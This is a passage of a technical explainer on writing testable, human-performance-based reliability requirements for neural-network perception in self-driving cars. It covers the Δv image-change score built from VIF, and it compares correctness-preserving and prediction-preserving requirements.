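# Machine-verifiable reliability requirements for learned perception in safety-critical systems

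## What a reliability requirement for a perception component says

A perception component is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. In a self-driving car, it produces labels, boxes or outlines for the cars, signs and people in camera images, and the rest of the software uses that description to steer and brake. The best perception components are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Engineers who build safety-critical systems (systems whose failure can injure or kill) normally start from a written requirement for each part and then check the part against it, but learned perception components usually don't have one.

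A reliability requirement specifies a kind of change to the image, such as frost, blur or sensor noise, and a limit on its amount. Up to that limit, the component's output must stay as good as before or stay the same. The approach described here bases the limit on how much change people tolerate when they do the same task.

### Vision tasks and ground truth

Most of the work concerns three tasks. In classification, the component gives one label to a whole image, such as "car" or "not a car". In detection, it draws a labelled box around each object in the image. In segmentation, it labels every pixel, which gives the outline of a pedestrian rather than a box around them. Engineers score a component on any of these tasks by comparing its output with the ground truth, which is the label, box or outline they take as correct for that image.

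Ground truth mostly comes from human annotators, so a perception component's output counts as correct when it agrees with their labels. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) explains that, for object recognition, a person has to place a box around each object in each training image and assign it a class. People miss objects and place boxes badly. They also need rules for odd cases, such as a pedestrian's reflection, an example given in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025), which proposes a way to write such rules down. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average matched only 81% of their own earlier labels. Labelling street scenes is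 a different task, but annotators may be inconsistent there too.

### Why nobody writes the specification down

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked what a complete requirement would look like for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, such as a pedestrian detector. They thought that writing such a specification might be impossible for some tasks. The first difficulty is defining the concept. Shahbeigi and Hawkins call "pedestrian" inherently unspecifiable because everyone can recognise a pedestrian but nobody has a definition that a program could apply.

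Even a concept that people agree on is hard to express in terms of the component's input. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) contrasts the requirement "Always detect pedestrians" with the series of raw pixels the network receives. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that the learned component shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane. A driving instructor would easily understand this rule, but the component receives images of 900 by 256 pixels. A definition of "in the same lane" in pixels would have to cover solid, dashed and double lines, worn paint, curves, changes of light, and vehicles of every type and colour. According to Mozumder and colleagues, no existing specification method can do this.

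So developers collect examples instead, and let the network work out the rule. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues point out in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* that the whole appeal of machine learning is that it produces the function without a detailed specification. That makes it awkward to ask for one afterwards. The National Academies report concludes that the specification for each learned component is a set of training examples, which will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input.

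The lack of a specification has practical consequences. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) notes that specifications are the basis for unit tests and modular design as well as mathematical proof. If the networks that estimate lane position and following distance came with reasonable error bounds, engineers could analyse the rest of the car with well-established control theory, but these networks come with none. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists specification as a persistent bottleneck.

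Researchers have tried several ways around the difficulty of specifying perception exactly. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle, such as keeping a minimum distance from any object, without specifying the learned component exactly. Such a requirement is much easier to write, but it doesn't specify how good the detector has to be. Miao and colleagues use a "perception contract", which gives, for each true state of the vehicle, a set of perception outputs that keeps the vehicle safe under a particular controller. The contract does apply to the component itself, but a new controller may need a new contract. Mozumder and colleagues keep the if-then form of the driving rule and use an image generator to produce test images that fit the "if" part.

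All of these are deliberately incomplete. They state a condition that a correct component must satisfy, but a component could satisfy it and still be wrong. Reliability requirements are incomplete in the same way, and they use human performance as the standard.

### What "machine-verifiable" asks for

*Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods* (Bail, 2008) summarises an older standard for software requirements, under which a requirement is verifiable if some finite, cost-effective process can show that the software meets it. For a requirement to be machine-verifiable, a program must also be able to run that process and return pass or fail without a person interpreting the wording.

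Requirements written in ordinary engineering prose are too vague for a program to check. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from a conventional requirement for a lane detector: when lane markings are visible, it shall output their positions to the next module. This leaves out how far off the positions may be, how often the detector may miss a marking, and on what roads. The paper replaces it with numerical limits. Recall, the share of real lane markings that the detector finds, must exceed 0.910, and precision, the share of its detections that are real, must exceed 0.995. A program can compute both from a set of images with ground truth and compare them with the limits.

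A pass of this kind holds only for the finite set of images tested and, with some statistics, for the population they came from. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the requirement holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody thought of testing, and typically supplies a counterexample if it doesn't. Such a proof is often infeasible. According to the National Academies report, existing proof methods cover only narrow kinds of image change and don't scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. A requirement can therefore be machine-verifiable by test even when no one knows how to prove that a component meets it.

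Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that pass or fail is the right kind of answer. Suppose that 200 images out of 1,000 contain a stop sign, and a program returns 400 images, 190 of which contain one. Its recall is 95% and its precision 47.5%. The program is useful for gathering training images if people check the 400 afterwards. In a moving car, the same precision would cause constant needless braking and risk rear-end collisions. Because the same scores are acceptable in one use and unacceptable in the other, Berry concludes that the decision takes engineering judgement.

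That seems right about where the limits come from, but it is less damaging to automatic checking, since a program can apply the limits once someone has chosen them for a particular use. Berry suggests choosing them by measuring how well people do the task and requiring the machine to match that, which is close to the idea behind reliability requirements. Passing the check is still only as meaningful as the judgement used to set the limits.

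### The three parts of a requirement

The human yardstick took a definite form in a 2020 position paper by Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. Researchers already tested networks for robustness to small changes in an image, but nobody had said systematically what counts as small. The paper's proposal is that a perception component must cope with any modification that would not change what a person perceives. A requirement then has three parts:

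- a transformation, meaning a defined operation on the image with adjustable parameters. Adding Gaussian noise is one: each pixel gets a random offset from a bell curve, and the parameters are the curve's mean and variance.
- a range of values for those parameters, which ends where human performance would begin to suffer.
- a statement, for each output of the component, of whether it must stay fixed (an *invariant* output) or change correspondingly (an *equivariant* one).

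The third part needs care because one component can have both equivariant and invariant outputs. If a transformation moves a car 40 pixels to the right, the position of the detector's box is equivariant and must also move 40 pixels to the right. The label "car" and the size of the box are invariant. The set of detections is also invariant, so the detector must still find everything it found before and report nothing new. Added noise doesn't move anything, so every output must stay the same.

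To fill in the range, Hu and colleagues search through parameter values and check at each one whether a person could still do the task. Rather than asking a person every time, they use an image quality metric, a formula that estimates how a picture looks to a human viewer. They also separate changes that people can't see from visible changes that leave the objects recognisable. The case for invariance is immediate when people can't see the change, but somebody has to argue it separately for each type of visible change.

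Some changes don't fit the scheme. Nobody has a formula for changing a pedestrian's clothes, and a shadow across part of an object destroys some of the structure in the image even though people still recognise the object. The paper leaves both as open problems.

### The YOLO v4 demonstration

To show that such a requirement can be tested, Hu and colleagues ran YOLO v4, a leading object detector at the time, on one street scene from a public driving dataset. The transformation was Gaussian noise with mean 0. Their search used a metric that checks whether a distortion is visible, and gave a variance range of 0 to 0.067 for this image. They then added noise with variance 0.001, near the bottom of that range, and ran the detector again. It now labelled a sign beside a red building as a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the original.

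Either difference violates the requirement, which allows no change in the output under noise. The paper then calls this version of YOLO unsafe for automated driving, but one image is weak support for that conclusion. The image shows that the requirement can be tested and that the detector violated it at least once. It doesn't show how often the detector fails, which might be in one street scene in three or one in ten thousand.

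The word "invisible" also needs care, because it is based on the formula and not on viewers' judgments. The paper doesn't state the scale of its pixel values. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, a common convention, then a variance of 0.067 means a typical offset of about 0.26 per pixel. That is roughly a quarter of the range, and it's hard to believe that people would overlook it. The word is more plausible for the failing image, whose typical offset of about 0.03 on the same scale would look like a faint grain at most. Still, an upper limit like this one is a reason to measure tolerance with people.

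Detectors newer than YOLO v4 are still sensitive to image corruption. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR all lose accuracy steadily as corruption increases. In *Differences in Detection* (2026), Gaussian noise considerably degrades the performance of a detector whose core network was designed for robustness, and the detector finds some objects only after noise is added, much like the car in the YOLO v4 example. Both studies used graded levels of corruption rather than a limit taken from human viewers, so they show that corruption impairs detection but not whether it does so within the range that people tolerate.

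For one of its two datasets, *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) added noise before resizing the images, and the resizing probably smoothed some of it away. The definition of a transformation must therefore state when in the processing it applies, or two teams could test the same requirement and get different results.

### Preserving correct answers or preserving answers

The newly found car violates the requirement because the output changed, even though the car was really there and the detector did better with the noise than without it. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the component has to preserve. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) addresses this with two separate requirements, which a later section defines formally.

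Correctness preservation requires the component to score at least as well against ground truth on changed images as on the originals, provided the changes are no larger than people tolerate.

Prediction preservation requires that, when images are changed by no more than people tolerate, the component keeps its original outputs as often as it does when the images have barely changed.

The extra car counts as a gain under correctness preservation, but it counts against the detector under prediction preservation because it differs from the earlier output. Prediction preservation needs no ground truth, however, so engineers can check it on unlabelled images. Each requirement also has its own limit on visual change, measured from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (all visual information lost). For recognising cars under artificial frost, Hu and colleagues put the limits at 0.84 for correctness and 0.91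 for predictions. These changes are much larger than the nearly invisible ones that earlier robustness checks covered.

A component can satisfy both requirements and still perform poorly. A classifier that answers "no pedestrian" to every image satisfies prediction preservation perfectly, because its output never changes. It also satisfies correctness preservation, because it performs as poorly on frosted images as on clear ones, provided the mix of images stays the same. Mozumder and colleagues argue more generally that robustness alone does not define what a correct component must do. An engineer who relies on either requirement also needs to set a minimum level of performance on the original images, as Shahbeigi and colleagues do for their lane detector.

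## Measuring how much an image has changed

The limits on visual change, such as 0.84 and 0.91 for artificial frost, are values of a score from 0 to 1, written Δv. The 2020 proposal instead set its limits in the transformation's own parameters, such as the variance of added noise. Two years later Hu and colleagues replaced those parameters with Δv, so a threshold's meaning now depends on how they calculate Δv.

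### Why parameters and pixel errors fall short

The same brightness setting can have opposite effects on two images. Brightening a dark street scene makes the objects in it easier to see, but brightening an already bright scene turns many pixels fully white, which erases the differences between them and makes the objects harder to see. A requirement that allowed a fixed increase in brightness would therefore be trivial for one image and severe for another. The problem is worse for transformations with several parameters, because a small change in one parameter may have a small or large effect depending on the others.

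Equal steps in a corruption parameter don't produce equal changes in appearance. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) drew parameter values evenly from their full ranges and made 50,000 images for each type of corruption. The frost images covered the whole Δv scale of visual change, but the images with shot noise, a kind of sensor grain, covered only 59% of it. The amount of shot noise grows exponentially with its parameter, so sampling the parameter evenly mostly skips the mild levels.

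An alternative is to measure the difference between the two images directly with mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. MSE is a poor guide to what people see because it ignores where the differences are and what they do to the picture. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, raising every pixel by 10 gives an MSE of 100, and most viewers would hardly care about the change. Changing only 1% of the pixels, by 100 each, gives the same MSE, but those pixels could be the ones that show a pedestrian.

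Sheikh and Bovik show the same problem with real pictures in *Image Information and Visual Quality*. They took one photograph and stretched its contrast, blurred it or compressed it, adjusting each change until the MSE was about the same. The blurred and compressed versions look clearly worse than the original, but the contrast-stretched version looks better. *Scene Perceived Image Perceptual Score (SPIPS)* (2025) still lists the weak correlation between MSE and human perception as a long-known fault.

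### How Δv works

Δv combines two image quality metrics, both of which compare a changed image with its original. Image quality metrics originated in work on compression and display.

*VSNR* (Chandler and Hemami, 2007) introduces the visual signal-to-noise ratio. The metric first estimates how strong a distortion must be for a person to notice it in a given image, since busy texture can hide noise that would stand out against a clear sky. If the distortion is weaker than this threshold, VSNR is infinite and the calculation stops. Otherwise, a further stage computes a finite score, but Δv uses only the infinite case. VSNR works with physical brightness and viewing angle, so applying it requires assuming a screen and a viewing distance.

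The main measure here is visual information fidelity (VIF). Sheikh and Bovik treat seeing as a noisy channel. An image carries information, but the eye and brain add noise, so a viewer can extract only part of it. VIF is the amount of information a viewer could extract from the changed image, divided by the amount the viewer could extract from the original.

To calculate it, a program splits each image into layers of detail at different scales and orientations (a wavelet transform). It then looks at small blocks of each layer and describes the change in each block with two numbers. The gain, g, is the factor by which the original detail has grown or shrunk, so blur gives a gain below 1. The other number, V, is the variance of any noise that the change has added. If S is the variance of the original detail and N is the variance of the viewer's own visual noise, then each piece of detail contributes

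- ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits in the original image, and
- ½ log₂(1 + g²S/(N + V)) bits in the changed image.

VIF is the sum of the second expression over the image divided by the sum of the first. For example, if S is 15 times N, the original carries ½ log₂ 16, or 2 bits. If the distortion adds noise with four times the variance of the visual noise and leaves the gain at 1, S is only three times the total noise. The distorted image then carries ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit, so the VIF is 0.5. An unchanged image has a VIF of exactly 1. Increasing the contrast without adding noise gives a gain above 1 and therefore a VIF above 1, which is consistent with the stretched photograph looking better.

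In 2022 Hu and colleagues defined Δv for an original image and its transformed version as follows:

- Δv = 0 if VSNR is infinite (nobody would notice the change) or if VIF is above 1 (the change improved the image);
- Δv = 1 − VIF in every other case.

This solves the brightness problem. Δv is 0 when brightening makes a dark image clearer, however far the parameter moved, and it rises when brightening washes out a bright image. Shen and colleagues later dropped VSNR and kept only the larger of 0 and 1 − VIF. Their version is simpler, but a change that nobody would notice no longer automatically gets a 0. Two teams comparing thresholds should therefore check that they use the same definition.

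### Reading a value of Δv

Hu and colleagues give two examples made from one photograph of a car. A change in brightness has a Δv of 0.507, and a defocus blur has one of 0.985. By the formula, the blurred image keeps only 1.5% of the original's visual information. Yet they say that people can easily recognise the car in it, while ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, misclassifies it.

Such a high score makes more sense given what VIF measures. In their tests, Sheikh and Bovik summed only the finest layer of detail, which holds texture and sharp edges. An image of a car can lose nearly all of that detail and still show the car's outline. So a Δv of 0.84 doesn't mean that 84% of what a driver needs is gone. Nor can we tell from the scale alone where recognition begins to fail, which takes the experiments with people described in a later section.

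The same Δv can also mean different things for different transformations. Shen and colleagues show a photograph with three amounts of frost, at Δv values of 0.005, 0.71 and 0.96. A poster by Hu and colleagues describes frost at 0.96 as unrecognisable to people, although the car blurred to 0.985 was still recognisable. These are single images, but they fit the results of Sheikh and Bovik's test of VIF, in which 20 to 25 people rated each of 779 distorted images, made from 29 photographs with five kinds of distortion. For images of good to medium quality, a given VIF corresponded to about the same rating whatever the distortion, but for poor images the rating also depended on the kind of distortion. The limits for frost lie towards that poor end, so it makes sense for Hu and colleagues to set a separate threshold for each transformation.

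VIF did well in that test overall. After a curve was fitted to put the scores on the viewers' scale, VIF's correlation with the ratings was 0.949, against 0.826 for PSNR, which is MSE on a logarithmic scale. But the viewers rated how visible and annoying the flaws were, and were not asked to do a driving task such as finding a pedestrian. The five distortions were noise, blur, two kinds of compression and transmission errors, so the test did not cover frost or fog. The result supports using VIF to rank images by damage, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a person could still do a driving task with them.

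### Changes that Δv misses

VIF assumes that each small region of the changed image is a weakened or strengthened copy of the same region in the original, plus noise. Blur, noise and changes of contrast fit that description well. Rotation and a new camera position don't, because they move the details somewhere else. If a camera tilts by a few degrees, a person sees the same street, but the regions no longer line up and VIF can fall sharply. Shen and colleagues accordingly limit Δv to pixel-level corruption and leave geometric change to future measures. (Some mathematical proofs do cover changes of viewpoint, without using Δv.)

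Occlusion causes the opposite error. If a lorry hides a child, the region with the child has lost everything that matters, but the score stays low because most of the image is intact. Even a change that VIF can describe may do its harm in one small area. A distant pedestrian who fills 20 by 50 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image takes up about 0.05% of it. If blur erased only the pedestrian, and information were spread evenly over the image, Δv would be about 0.0005. Even if the pedestrian held ten times as much information per pixel as the average, Δv would be only about 0.005, the value that Shen and colleagues give for a barely visible trace of frost. VIF also adds up gains and losses over the whole image, so better contrast in the road surface could cancel out the loss of the pedestrian.

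This matters more for detection in street scenes than for classification, where one object usually fills much of the image. Sheikh and Bovik point out that a program can calculate VIF in a small window that slides across the image, producing a map of where the quality has dropped. To address this problem, a requirement could use that map to limit the change within each object's box, or within the worst window. Either limit would need new thresholds, since the existing ones come from whole-image scores.

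VIF can also miss changes in colour. Sheikh and Bovik tested it using only the brightness of each pixel, though they suggested adding colour later. In that form, a change that turned a red traffic light green at the same brightness would have a Δv of 0. Two of the eight transformations that Hu and colleagues chose, an RGB shift and colour jitter, mainly alter colour. Unless the software extends VIF to colour, the scores for these two transformations reflect only their effects on brightness.

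### Newer measures of similarity

Since VIF appeared, researchers have built measures from neural networks. One of these, LPIPS, runs both images through a trained network and compares the network's internal responses (*Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, 2025). Shen and colleagues considered LPIPS and a similar measure, DISTS, but kept VIF. VIF takes little computation and is still competitive in accuracy, and we can tell from its mathematics which transformations it suits. For a learned measure, this depends on the training images, in ways that may be hard to predict.

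Learned measures help with some changes that VIF can't handle. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) notes that PSNR, LPIPS and SSIM (which compares local brightness, contrast and structure) often don't match human judgments when the camera angle shifts slightly. It finds DreamSim, a measure trained on human judgments of similarity, more promising. However, DreamSim gives more weight to damage on prominent objects than to damage in the background, where a distant pedestrian would be. *A unified Benchmark for Multi-Frame Image Restoration under Severe Refractive Warping* (2026) says that scores from two large vision models, DINO and CLIP, best match human judgments of quality, but warns that such measures can miss fine structural errors.

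According to *CLPIPS* (2026), similarity measures in general still do not fully reproduce human judgments about a specific task. A learned measure would also make a reliability requirement somewhat circular, because the network measuring how much an image has changed may have been trained similarly to the network under test. If both are insensitive to the same kind of damage, the test could miss it. VIF therefore remains a reasonable choice for blur and noise, though no measure is yet an obvious replacement for it when the viewpoint changes.

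### Choosing which transformations to test

Engineers also need to know which changes matter, and they can't learn this from a score for the size of a change. Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP for this purpose, a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues built the checklist (*CV-HAZOP*) using a hazard and operability analysis, a standard method of risk assessment. They traced the light from its source, through the air, to the objects and into the camera, and then the data into the algorithm. This gave seven locations with a total of 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the air. They combined each parameter with 17 guide words, such as "no", "less" or "other than", and asked experts what each combination could mean. The 884 combinations produced 947 meaningful entries, because one combination can have several meanings.

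Hu and colleagues started from 1,470 entries, a larger total that probably reflects a later or fuller version of the list. The list has kept growing, and *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) puts it at over 1,000 entries. Hu and colleagues kept 954 entries. They removed hazards in the algorithm, since those don't change the image, and hazards that concern the number of cameras, since no change to a single image can represent them. They also removed hazards that involve time, such as a flickering light or an object that moves faster than expected.

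A transformation counts as safety-related if it matches one of the remaining entries. To check, an engineer works out where in the process the change happens, which property it affects and how. Defocus blur happens in the camera and reduces its focus, which is entry 1018. Hu and colleagues applied this check to 50 transformations from two software collections, Albumentations and ImageNet-C, and narrowed them down in three steps:

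- 45 remained after they dropped the transformations that match no hazard.
- 31 remained after they dropped those that can't produce a continuous range of images. Conversion to greyscale, for example, has no "slightly more".
- 8 remained after they kept one transformation for each checklist entry: RGB shift, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

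The group's online *Transformations Collection* gives a slightly different account. It lists 49 unique transformations at the start, and it shows that only nine of the 14 removed when the list went from 45 to 31 lacked a continuous range. It marks the other five as not applicable, including zoom blur and elastic distortion, which both move parts of the picture.

The final cut, from 31 to 8, seems the hardest to defend. The online list groups snow, fog, frost and frosted-glass blur under one heading, the texture of the medium, so frost represents all four. Shen and colleagues later measured how people cope with frost and glass blur, and found that glass blur affects them the way other blurs do, but frost does not. Testing one transformation per entry is a fair way to save money in a first experiment, but it isn't evidence that a component that handles frost will also handle fog.

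The poster *What to Check* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) outlines an automatic method for selecting transformations systematically. A program extracts the change of scene from written descriptions of hazards, such as "frost on the windshield", and of transformations, such as "add artificial frost", and pairs these two because both concern frost. This would save a lot of manual matching, but a match between descriptions can't establish that the artificial frost looks like real frost.

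### Artificial weather and real weather

The software collections were not designed to imitate weather closely. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) explains that benchmarks such as ImageNet-C apply the same settings to every image and prioritize control over physical realism. Simulations for driving research are usually based on physics instead. In Koschmieder's law, a common model of fog, light from an object fades exponentially with distance, so the far end of a street disappears while the car in front stays clear. A uniform haze over the whole image can have the same Δv as this fog but hide quite different parts of the scene.

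*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared segmentation models' scores on artificially corrupted images with their scores on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
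| Average of all types | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicts performance in real fog better than artificial fog does, which suggests that a transformation's name is a weak guide to what it simulates. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports a similar pattern but concludes that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones, so researchers needn't collect images of real conditions. The figures better support the more cautious reading that an average of many corruptions may be good enough for ranking models, but an engineer with a requirement about fog needs an accurate simulation of fog.

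Because correlation ignores scale, even a perfect correlation could show that the best model in artificial snow is also the best in real snow without showing which real snowfall corresponds to a Δv of 0.8. Nobody can measure Δv directly in most real images, since it requires the undamaged original for comparison. *FogDrive* (2026) points out that light and traffic also differ in real fog, and that there is usually no clear image of the same scene. Real test sets can also be small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one, Foggy Driving, that has 101 images.

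*FogDrive* supplies the missing originals with a driving simulator, which can render the same scene both clear and at several densities of fog. In its experiments, PSNR and SSIM failed to predict how well detectors performed. VIF uses a different formula and may do better, but it also compares whole images with a clear original, so it should be tested the same way before anyone relies on Δv for fog.

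Each of the requirements so far varies one transformation at a time, but real weather can combine several. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) adds fog, rain, falling snow, snow on the ground and low light to real street scenes, alone and in groups of two or three, which gives 102 altered versions of each scene. A program could calculate Δv for each version because the clear original is available. People would still have to look at fog at night to establish the tolerated range for that combination.

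## Requirements to preserve accuracy and requirements to preserve predictions

To turn Δv into a requirement, an engineer needs a limit on it and a condition the component must satisfy up to that limit. Hu and colleagues defined correctness preservation and prediction preservation for vision tasks in general, but the definitions are easiest to follow for classification, where each output is a single label.

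### Correctness preservation

The definition uses these symbols:

- f is the perception component, and f(x) is its output for an image x.
- f∗ is the ground truth, so f∗(x) is the correct output for x.
- P_X is the distribution of original images, meaning the kinds of image the component will receive and how common each kind is.
- T is the transformation. It turns x into a changed image x′ using a parameter setting c, and P_C gives the probability of each setting.
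- P_T is the distribution of pairs (x, x′). To draw a pair, a tester picks an original from P_X, picks a setting from P_C and applies T.
- m is a performance measure that compares outputs with the ground truth. For classification it is accuracy, the share of images with the right label.
- t_c is the visual change at which people's accuracy begins to fall, which comes from experiments.

The requirement is

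m(f, f∗, P_T given Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(f, f∗, P_X).

The left side is performance on changed images with a Δv of at most t_c, and the right side is performance on the originals. If a classifier gets 96% of the originals right, it must get at least 96% of the frosted images right, up to the limit for frost. Human performance affects the requirement only through t_c, so the classifier doesn't have to be as accurate as people.

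Strictly, f∗ applies to the changed image, so someone would have to label the frosted image itself. Testers rarely have such labels, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, and they normally reuse the original's label. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) distinguish tests that compare the new output with the old output, the old true label or the new true label. The choice makes no difference if the component labelled the original correctly and the change preserves the true label. Frost doesn't turn a car into something else, but a colour shift could turn a red traffic light green. A test that reused the old label would then penalise a component for labelling the new image correctly.

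The limit on Δv can also alter the mix of images. A dark scene may stay within the limit after almost any increase in brightness, but a bright scene does so only after a small one. Suppose that half the originals are dark, and that a classifier gets 90% of the dark scenes and 98% of the bright ones right, or 94% overall. If dark scenes make up two-thirds of the pairs within the limit, the classifier scores only about 92.7% on the changed images even if it never changes a label, so it would fail because of the sampling. The checking procedure of Hu and colleagues avoids this by picking the original first and then finding a setting that stays within the limit, so that each original counts equally. A tester who works directly from the formula should do the same.

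### Prediction preservation and its baseline

Prediction preservation replaces m with a similarity score, s, that needs no ground truth. It starts from a distance d between the outputs for x and x′. In classification, d is 0 if the two labels are the same and 1 if they differ. The score s is 1 minus the average of d, which is simply the share of pairs in which the component keeps its label. The requirement is

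s(f, P_T given Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(f, P_T given Δv ≤ ε),

where t_p is the limit for this requirement and ε is a very small visual change. *Reliability Requirements*, an online supplement to the group's later work on object detection, writes both requirements with a general symbol for the measure, so the same inequalities can also cover boxes and outlines.

To preserve predictions, Hu and colleagues use the component's score under minimal change as the target, rather than its score on the originals as in correctness preservation. A component's output for an original always matches itself, so using the originals would make s equal 1, and the requirement would forbid even one changed label anywhere in the tolerated range. Hu and colleagues say that this is not necessarily achievable. To find ε, they rank the pairs by Δv and take a low quantile, which was the lowest 5% in their experiments with people.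 *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) uses a similar check when testing whether compression changes a model's decisions. It reruns the uncompressed model with its inputs grouped and ordered differently, to count how many decisions change without compression.

The resulting target is strict because the range up to t_p includes the pairs up to ε. The overall share can reach the baseline only if the remaining pairs, which have larger changes, keep their labels at least as often on average as the mildest ones. A component that keeps 99.5% of its labels under the faintest frost must also keep at least 99.5% on average across the heavier frost in the range. If it keeps every label under the faintest frost, it may not change any label in the range.

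Unstable components have an easier target. A classifier that keeps 80% of its labels both under minimal change and over the whole range passes, while one that keeps 100% under minimal change and 99% over the whole range fails, although most engineers would prefer it. The value of ε also depends on how the tester samples. For shot noise, sampling the parameter evenly mostly skips the mild levels, so even the lowest 5% of pairs may contain visible noise. That could lower the baseline and make the requirement easier to meet. A pass is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also publishes ε and the baseline score.

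### Reliability distance and the brightness example

The reliability distance is the required score minus the achieved score. For correctness preservation, it is accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the changed images. For prediction preservation, it is s under minimal change minus s over the whole tolerated range. A distance of zero means that the component just meets the requirement, and a negative distance means that it does better than required. A positive distance is the amount by which it falls short.

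Hu and colleagues illustrate both requirements with a ResNet50 classifier, three photographs, and six versions of those photographs at altered brightness. With only six pairs, they set ε at the median, so the three mildest versions provide the baseline for prediction preservation.

| Requirement | Required | Achieved | Reliability distance | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness preservation | 1/3 of labels correct | 2/6 of labels correct | 0 | Yes |
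| Prediction preservation | 3/3 of labels kept | 5/6 of labels kept | 1/6 | No |

ResNet50 kept all three labels on the mild versions, so one was right and two were wrong, as on the originals. It changed one label on the stronger versions, but one of the three was still right, so it must have replaced one wrong label with another.

Whether that should count as a failure is debatable. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which studies compressed language models, counts only answers that change between right and wrong, partly because users may care less about a change from one wrong answer to another. That method would count no changes for ResNet50 in this example. But it requires ground truth, and prediction preservation is useful mainly because it can be checked without ground truth.

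### Whose labels the component must preserve

Hu and colleagues' formal definition of prediction preservation compares a component's label for a changed image with the same component's label for the original, without using the ground truth or people's labels. Human labels are used only to set t_p, the point at which people's labels for changed images begin to match their labels for the originals less often. At one point, Hu and colleagues describe prediction preservation in terms of "the percentage of labels humans can preserve" after a change. Taken literally, this phrase describes people, so no component could pass or fail it.

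A requirement to agree with human labels would give different results from both. For example, most people might glance at a photograph of an oddly shaped car and label it "not a car". A classifier that outputs "car" both before and after a little frost is added to the image preserves its prediction and is correct, but disagrees with people. One that outputs "not a car" both times also preserves its prediction and agrees with people, but is wrong. Checking agreement would also require human labels for every test image, whereas checking prediction preservation requires people only once, to set the limit.

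Correctness preservation is closer to agreement with people, because ground truth mostly comes from human annotators. But annotators can study an image for as long as they need, while the participants in these experiments saw each image for only a fifth of a second.

### How changed predictions limit the loss of accuracy

The two requirements are linked if the transformation leaves every true label unchanged. For a given set of pairs, let

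- a be the share where the component is right before the change and wrong after it,
- b be the share where it is wrong before and right after, and
- c be the share where it is wrong both times, but with different labels.

The share of changed predictions is a + b + c. The loss of accuracy is a − b, because the newly right answers offset some of the newly wrong ones. Since b and c can't be negative, the loss of accuracy can't exceed the share of changed predictions.

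There is an upper bound on changed predictions too. If the labels before and after differ, at most one of them can be right, so each changed prediction involves at least one error. The share of changed predictions therefore can't exceed the error rate before plus the error rate after. Putting the two bounds together gives

loss of accuracy ≤ share of changed predictions ≤ error rate before + error rate after.

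Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, prove the upper bound for two separately trained networks that receive the same image. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) derives it from the triangle inequality, by which the distance between the two sets of predictions is at most the sum of their distances from the true labels. The same argument works for one network before and after a change in the image.

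Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on a set of 1,000 images, both with and without frost. The loss of accuracy is zero, but up to 10% of the predictions may have changed. The full 10% change if the 50 images it gets wrong with frost are all different from the 50 it gets wrong without frost. If it gets the same 50 wrong in the same way, no predictions change.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine where in that range a component lies. *Sirius-Tiamat* notes that a model can change 3% of its answers and keep its accuracy if the new correct answers offset the new errors. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained the same kind of network five times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy was about 91.7% each time, but pairs of the trained networks disagreed on about 8% of the images on average. The upper bound at that accuracy is about 16.7%.

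These bounds apply only when all the scores come from the same pairs. For frost, t_c is 0.84 and t_p is 0.91, so an engineer can't directly use the published result for one requirement to bound the other.

### Passing one requirement and failing the other

A classifier that always answers "no pedestrian" satisfies a requirement to preserve predictions, and so can one that is consistently wrong in other ways. If a software bug swapped the labels "car" and "not a car", a 95% accurate classifier would become 5% accurate, but s would not change.

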